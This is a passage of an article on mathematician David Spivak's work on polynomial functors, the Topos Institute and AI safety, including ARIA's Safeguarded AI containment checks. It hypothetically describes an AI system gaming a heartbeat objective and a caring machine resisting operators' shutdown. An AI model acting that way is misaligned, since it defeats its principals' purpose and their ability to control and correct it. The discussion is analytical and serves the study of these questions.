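The accepted inputs can depend on the output but not on anything hidden in the state. Niu and Spivak defend this restriction by arguing that an outsider whose options change can see that something has changed, so the output must have changed too.

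Polynomials also allow the wiring to change. *Polynomials* (Spivak, 2020), slides for a seminar in Tallinn, gives the example of a company choosing between two suppliers. Each supplier outputs a part, and the company outputs 1 or 2 to choose a supplier and accepts a part as input. A single map of polynomials sends the company the part from the supplier it chose, so one formula covers both wirings and the switch between them.

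### Databases and machines in one category

Spivak calls the category of these polynomials Poly. He first thought that everything was information, which led him to databases, and later that everything was process, which led him to wiring diagrams. In the Tallinn slides, he says the two "converge in Poly".

He reached this conclusion by asking what lets a machine run for many steps instead of one. The polynomial S·y^S has extra structure that makes it a comonoid. One part picks out staying in the same state, and another combines two successive moves into one. When Spivak asked which other polynomials could have such a structure, the category theorist Richard Garner told him of Ahman and Uustalu's theorem that comonoids in Poly are the same as categories. The terms of the polynomial are the objects, and the exponent of each term is the set of arrows that leave that object.

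The polynomial y² + y also illustrates this. It can represent a category with two objects, A and B, and one arrow from A to B besides the identities. The term y² corresponds to A, which has two outgoing arrows, its identity and the arrow to B. The term y corresponds to B, whose only outgoing arrow is its identity. As a database schema, this category has a table for each object, and a column in table A refers to rows of table B. The polynomial alone doesn't determine the category, since the comonoid structure must also specify where each arrow ends and how arrows compose.

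In the abstract of his 2021 talk at the first Topos Institute Colloquium, preserved in the archive of the Category Theory Zulip chat server, Spivak noted that monoids in Poly generalise operads. So schemas, machines and rules for nesting all appear in one category, and theorems establish these connections.

Spivak has even called Poly "the language of computation". Joshua Meyers, whom he advised at the Topos Institute, was not yet convinced. Meyers (2022), in *Computation and Category Theory*, notes that Turing machines can carry out every computation, but that their definition involves many arbitrary choices. Being able to express every computation is therefore not enough to show that a formalism captures what computation is. Meyers thought one first had to say what an algorithm is without making such choices.

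### The book with Niu and the work since

Cambridge University Press published *Polynomial Functors: A Mathematical Theory of Interaction*, by Nelson Niu and Spivak, online on 27 September 2025 and in print on 16 October. The 488-page book began in 2020 as part of a joint project with David Jaz Myers on dynamical systems, which they later split into separate books. Spivak and Niu taught a livestreamed course from a draft in 2021. Spivak's home page still describes the book as "in preparation".

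The subject already had a following among category theorists. By Niu and Spivak's count, at least 12 of the 59 talks at the field's 2022 conference used Poly or its close relatives. Topos Institute's *Poly @ Work 2024* (2024) describes a two-week workshop for students, researchers and practitioners that Spivak, Sophie Libkind, Shaowei Lin and Nate Osgood ran in early 2024.

With Brandon Shapiro, Spivak has used polynomials to build "dynamic operads", in which an arrangement changes according to what passes through it. Their two main examples are neural networks, whose weights change with training, and prediction markets, in which forecasters gain or lose wealth. Suppose two forecasters each divide 50 dollars between rain and no rain in proportion to the probabilities they assign. One gives rain a probability of 80% and stakes 40 dollars on it, while the other gives it 40% and stakes 20. If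 it rains and they share the 100 dollars in proportion to those stakes, the first ends up with about 67 dollars and the second with about 33, so the better forecaster has twice the influence next time. Dynamic operads still allow nesting, so a forecaster can itself be a market. With Libkind, Spivak has made a simplified model of Hebbian learning, in which connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are active together.

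Spivak's recent talks range from pure mathematics to physics and biology. In July 2025 he presented a model of how control and data flow through a program. At a biology meeting in January 2026 he tried to explain category theory in 15 minutes, and in March he spoke about inventiveness and the origin of life. In his review talk for AFOSR that August, he put backpropagation and the heat and wave equations in one framework. In July and September he spoke on ways of constructing categories with Kan extensions, a standard method for extending a functor to a larger category.

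### Doubts about applied category theory

Wolchover estimates in *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?*, a *Quanta Magazine* essay of March 2026, that more than 100 mathematicians now work on applied category theory. Outsiders are often sceptical. The main practical objection is the time and effort required. Amar Hadzihasanovic, who works in the field, says that scientists ask how long it would take to rebuild a model on new principles, and that "it's a big investment before you can reap the benefits". Climate science was one of the first targets of the mathematician John Baez, but he and others concede that they have made no headway there. Climate models already work well enough, even though their parts fit together without much mathematical rigour.

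The work in epidemiology has gone better, though slowly. Osgood, who worked on Canada's pandemic response, developed a program called StockFlow with Baez and others. It lets specialists build separate models of an outbreak and combine them. Baez argues that conventional software makes mistakes easy because it accepts the number 35 without recording whether it means people, dollars or doses. The mathematician Tom Leinster calls StockFlow "serious stuff", but few epidemiologists use it so far. Osgood is teaching it to his students, hoping the next generation will use it.

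Other practitioners reply that tools built once can serve many fields, so the investment is shared, and that it will look better as systems become more complex. Spivak answers a different objection, which he attributes to Karl Popper, that a theory which explains everything explains nothing. He replies that one could make the same complaint about mathematics as a whole. He compares category theory to a stem cell, which does no work until it specialises but whose descendants work well together.

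Spivak's reply shows that a general theory need not be empty, but it leaves open how much effort the theory takes to learn and use. The other replies mostly concern future benefits and don't settle this either. One way to reduce the effort may be to build tools like Matriarch, whose users never had to learn the mathematics. For StockFlow, the most useful evidence would be a comparison with conventional software in modeling the same outbreak, measuring how long each model took to build and how many errors it contained.

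## The Topos Institute, AI safety and Spivak's views on AI

### An institute outside the university

Software like StockFlow needs years of maintenance, and universities give researchers little reason to provide it. Brendan Fong, the Topos Institute's chief executive, made this point in a 2025 interview with FreakTakes, a newsletter about how research organisations work. He also complained that academic posts and prizes go to individuals, and that departments prefer to cover many fields, so specialists in a small field rarely work in the same building. He said founding an institute was the only way for them to work together every day. A start-up could also have brought them together, but it would have had to put its investors first, and Topos wanted to make tools for the public.

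Fong compares the tool he has in mind to a spreadsheet, but users would work with the concepts of their own field instead of translating them into numbers. In his example, an oceanographer and an atmospheric physicist both need water in a climate model, but the physicist thinks much less about ice and much more about vapour and clouds. Fong wants each of them to keep their own concepts while software tracks how the two sets correspond. The plan resembles the network of ologs that Spivak and Kent imagined in 2011, but Topos develops its tools with particular groups of scientists and engineers, often under contract, so each tool has intended users from the start.

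Spivak and Fong planned the institute for ten months and incorporated it in October 2019, according to Topos Institute's *Spring 2021 Report* (2021). A later annual report, Topos Institute's *The Journey So Far, and The Path Ahead* (2022), gives the date as November. The institute is headquartered in Berkeley and opened a smaller office in Oxford. Fong (2021) recalls in *Welcome to the Topos Blog* that its official first day was in January 2021. Spivak sat on the founding board with Ilyas Khan and Ed Kmett. Khan, the founder of Cambridge Quantum Computing, chaired the board. Kmett was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does mathematical research on making smarter-than-human AI safe.

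By spring 2021 the institute had raised $1.6 million. About $947,000 came from research grants and contracts, whose funders included AFOSR. About $609,000 came from foundations, including Khan's Stanhill Foundation and two funds that support work on threats to humanity's future, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long Term Future Fund. The institute said it had hired six "PhD researchers", but its list of six includes its two founders and a doctoral student.

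By September 2022 the institute's total funding had passed $5 million, about 65% of it from competitive grants, which came with conditions. Fong estimates that at least half of what the institute received under its early contracts with DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for work it would have done anyway. He wants to raise that share close to 100%.

### Spivak's posts at Topos

Spivak began as Chief Scientist and led research on "connected intelligence", the intelligence that arises when many parts work together, such as neurons in a brain or people in a society. In August 2022 the institute began considering a director of research to coordinate its growing team. Shaowei Lin took the job in June 2023, and Spivak became Senior Scientist and Institute Fellow, according to Topos Institute's *Welcoming our new Director of Research, Shaowei Lin* (2023). The change gave Spivak more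 time for his own research, which had a new $1.8 million AFOSR grant. As a fellow he also looks for supporters in government, industry and philanthropy.

The grant is called Structure and Dynamics of Working Language. In Topos Institute's *Trustworthy Reification* (2024), a postdoc who joined the project explains its subject using the example of a pie. A recipe is abstract, but a particular person makes the pie from particular apples and eggs. The writer of the recipe has to trust the cook to adapt it, and the cook has to trust that the recipe works. Spivak is using polynomial functors, his mathematics of interfaces, to develop a mathematical account of how words lead to results in this way.

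Spivak now leads the Collective Intelligence group and is the institute's US treasurer. According to Topos Institute's *Collective intelligence*, the group studies how people make sense of things together and how different systems, such as two databases with different schemas, communicate. The institute lists a second current grant, Accountable Metaphysics. Outside the institute, Spivak recently founded the company Weve with Alexis Spivak to develop a "social manifestation tool" based on plausible fiction. Spivak's *Plausible Fiction* presents this as a method of caring for something so that more of its potential is realised.

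### The 2021 summit

The institute has done more in AI safety than Spivak has. It received in-kind support from MIRI, held a five-day retreat on AI safety strategy, and now gets much of its UK branch's funding from a British government agency. Spivak's own work in the area consists mainly of helping to organise a summit in 2021 and taking part in one of the British agency's projects. He also spoke in 2019 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, but his talk was a general one on applied category theory.

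The summit met online for six sessions over three weeks in May 2021. Spivak organised it with AI safety researchers Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant, and the Long Term Future Fund funded it with $50,000. Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021) describes a "hammer and nail situation" in which many people in AI safety wanted better abstractions for intelligence, agency and optimisation, and category theorists had tools for building abstractions.

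Spivak (2021) criticised utility functions in his talk *Cultivating Strategies*. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and an ideal agent acts to make that number as high as possible. Spivak objected that an agent needs a set of possible outcomes before it can put numbers on them, and that most of the interesting structure is in that set. He said that babies do not know by instinct that walls are hard, or even that they are there. They build up a world of possibilities by living in it, and he wanted to understand how. His objection shows that utility theory is an incomplete account of learning, though the theory may still give good advice once the outcomes are known.

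Spivak suggested thinking of living things as collections of strategies for using energy to keep themselves organised. Genes store some of these strategies, and people learn others. But he told the audience he was "still missing an essential feature: what drives it".

A year later, in *The "artificial" distinction*, Spivak (2022) made a related objection to models in which a person has a utility function over states of the world. If the person is part of the world, he argues, then so is the utility function, which must therefore assign a value to itself. If the person is outside the world, it is a mystery why they should care about it. He calls such models "motivationally self-contradictory". That seems too strong, because a person can value their own values without contradiction, as when a smoker prefers futures in which she no longer wants to smoke. The harder problem is computational,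 because an agent with a complete model of the world would need a model that contained itself.

J. Hirsh, a category theorist whom the organisers asked to record the summit, noticed that the category theorists and safety researchers often talked past each other. In Hirsh's *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*, a safety researcher wants to control AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, and a category theorist replies by asking whether a thermostat controls the temperature of a room or the temperature controls the thermostat. Spivak put the same question on one of his slides. Hirsh sympathised with the category theorists but could see why the safety researchers might feel heckled. In most of the conversations he heard, the category theorists questioned concepts but made no explicit attempt to go on to supply tools.

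The lectures were more constructive. Garrabrant, for example, presented a way to infer causes from statistics without deciding in advance what the variables are. Hirsh suggested a second summit to test whether any of the abstractions worked. The second summit, in January 2023, was about "healthy systems", and Spivak spoke there on whether polynomial functors might be relevant to them.

### Safeguarded AI

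Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, Baez (2025) describes the aim as "a mathematical box that can contain a powerful genie". Users specify a problem, the AI system proposes an answer, and the box releases the answer only if it passes a check.

Spivak is a named member of Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI, one of the projects in the programme. David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK leads the project, and the other members are Sophie Libkind, Owen Lynch and James Fairbanks. According to Baez's *Category Theorists in AI* (2025), Libkind, Myers and Lynch wrote the proposal and moved to Britain to carry it out.

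The check requires a world model, a precise description of the setting in which the AI system will act. Fong's example is the British power grid. An AI system might find a better way to run the grid, but a mistake could cut off power to the country. Engineers would therefore write down how the grid behaves (the world model) and what must never happen (the specification). The plan would come with a proof certificate, an argument that a computer can check efficiently, showing that the plan meets the specification in the modelled grid. If the world model is compositional, specialists can build its parts separately and then join them. Suppose two generators feed a line that can carry 100 megawatts. If one team proves that its generator never produces more than 70, and another proves that its own never produces more than 25, the line never has to carry more than 95. If the operator replaces the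 smaller generator with one that can reach 35, only that part of the model has to change, and the line could then have to carry 105, which would overload it.

A proof of this kind applies only to the model, so it offers no protection if a real generator exceeds its modelled limit. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* therefore calls for models that "soundly over approximate" their subject, meaning they allow for everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't. But a model that allows for too much will rule out good plans along with bad ones.

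The programme originally paid many teams of category theorists to design languages for world models and specifications, and Myers was supposed to combine their work. In 2025 its director, David Dalrymple, cut most of the teams from the main project. Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) lists the three parts that remained: software for programming with categories, some example applications, and Myers's "double operadic theory of systems", which describes how components combine into larger systems. Myers, Libkind and others were to write a 300-page account of the scheme by September 2026. Myers's framework relies on operads, as Spivak's 2013 work on wiring diagrams did. Baez also names his own research on joining open systems as an inspiration for the framework.

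ARIA also gave up its plan to fund specialised AI systems that would use the tools, because general-purpose AI had improved faster than it expected. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and he has become its technical adviser. ARIA published a new thesis in May 2026. AI agents now write software much faster than people can verify it, so the programme is building an open-source toolkit that large numbers of agents can use to produce software along with proofs that it is correct. It will first try the toolkit on cybersecurity.

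### Care and computation

Spivak's own writing on AI has taken a different direction from this engineering work. He has kept returning to what drives a living creature to learn and act, which was missing from his 2021 talk. By 2024 he was calling it care. In *All my relations*, Spivak (2024) told a conference on artificial general intelligence that people are "under-developed in our ability to track care".

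*Who cares about a computation?* (Spivak, 2026), an essay dated 12 August, begins with the people, often women, who did calculations for a living before machines could do them. Alan Turing noticed that they read symbols, erased them, wrote new ones, turned the page and kept track of where they were, and he designed a machine that did only those things. He left out why they did the work. Some may have cared about the mission, others about their families or mathematics. Spivak thinks it is a mistake to treat Turing's model as a description of the whole person, though he does not consider the omission a flaw in the model, which was about calculation.

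He says he has no theory of care yet, but he provisionally defines caring about something as seeing a possibility for it, such as a happy life for a child, and staying faithful to that possibility beyond any particular model, measurement or goal. A carer is answerable to the thing itself, whose condition can "reclaim our attention and reorganize our activity".

Suppose a hospital puts a computer in charge of a patient and defines success as detecting a heartbeat. The computer could succeed by installing a device that makes the sound of a heartbeat while the patient dies. If the hospital banned such devices, the computer might find another way to satisfy the rules without helping the patient. A nurse who cared would realise that the sound no longer meant anything and rush to the bedside. Spivak's point is that the nurse has no perfect list of rules either, but she can see when a rule has stopped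 serving the patient, and she wants to know how the patient is.

Spivak thinks present-day computers do not care about anything, but he bets that someone will invent machines that do, which he calls "careputers". He imagines an AI system that looks after the servers it runs on. To care about the servers, the system would have to do more than monitor them well. Damage to a server would have to bother it, and repairing the server would have to be an easier way to stop being bothered than ignoring the signal or switching it off. Animals evolved this way over billions of years, because those that could easily ignore hunger or danger died. Spivak says he does not know how to specify this for a machine, and suspects that it is the hardest part.

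Spivak considers the problem related to AI alignment but distinct from it. He says alignment research is usually about making a machine do what people want, whereas he is asking what it would take for a machine to want anything itself. The heartbeat example is relevant to both, since alignment researchers also worry about systems that meet the literal terms of an objective but defeat its purpose.

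A machine with wants of its own might also make alignment harder. Spivak wants its concern for the servers to be difficult to override, but if the operators decided to switch the servers off, a machine that cared about the servers as a parent cares about a child might try to stop them. He does not discuss this case. His closest remark is that a carer can hand over care once someone else takes it up, as parents do when a child learns to look after itself, but an operator who wants to close a server is not offering to look after it. He accepts that care is not the same as goodness, and gives Hitler as an example. His answer, that care based on a false understanding of its object never achieves its aim, does not address the harm it may do before it fails.

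Spivak compares intelligence to electric current and care to voltage. Power is the product of the two, so a large current without voltage does no work. He also conjectures that consciousness involves at least care and the ability to make sense of things, and that researchers might make more progress by studying these separately. He would also like an "accounting system for care". When people and machines produce something together, one can measure the money, energy and information they used, but not who saw the project's potential or who kept coming back to it when it went wrong.

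### Language models, danger and governance

Spivak's evidence about current AI comes from his own use of language models. As of 2026, he writes, "they do a poor job unless I keep on them", and the work falls apart if he stops paying attention. He may then give up on the model, but the unfinished project stays on his mind and he often returns to it, whereas the model resumes work only when he asks.

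This is one person's experience and may not hold for every kind of work. The AI agents that ARIA describes write software too fast for anyone to supervise every step. People also cannot keep up with checking whether the software is correct, so ARIA is paying for verification tools. Someone or something still has to check the results, even when agents work without close supervision.

An agent's ability to work unsupervised also doesn't show that it cares about the work. People choose the tasks and decide what counts as finishing them, and Spivak thinks the care lies in that choosing and judging. He grants that computers can pursue a goal through setbacks, so on his account an agent could finish every task and care about none of them. A more informative experiment would be to give an agent a measure of success that stops working partway through, such as a set of tests that a broken program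 still passes, and see whether the agent notices and repairs the program without being told to. But even a good result might not persuade Spivak, who thinks that caring for a thing requires both keeping track of it and wanting it to be well. He cannot yet specify what that wanting consists of, so his claim that computers lack it is hard to check.

Spivak has said more about the dangers of AI than about what governments should do. In his 2021 talk, he expected AI to run through human activity as databases, recommendation systems and shared documents, and described what was emerging as collective intelligence rather than a single superintelligent machine. He thought it could still be "quite dangerous", since it could concentrate greed and fear as money does, and he warned that people could wipe themselves out by inventing a new virus. He wanted to "align with that which creates us both" rather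 than control AI. He hoped that "elegant" general AI, if it came first, would outcompete AI built for control, though his slides contain no argument for this.

In the 2026 essay, Spivak says worries about job losses and social instability are justified and expects massive disruption, but he asks readers not to dwell on either "doom and gloom" or "hype and mania". He does not estimate the chance of a catastrophe in any of these talks and essays, or take a position on AI laws, treaties or a pause in development. His October 2024 talk, *How should one govern a plausible fiction platform?*, was about running such a platform, not public policy on AI.
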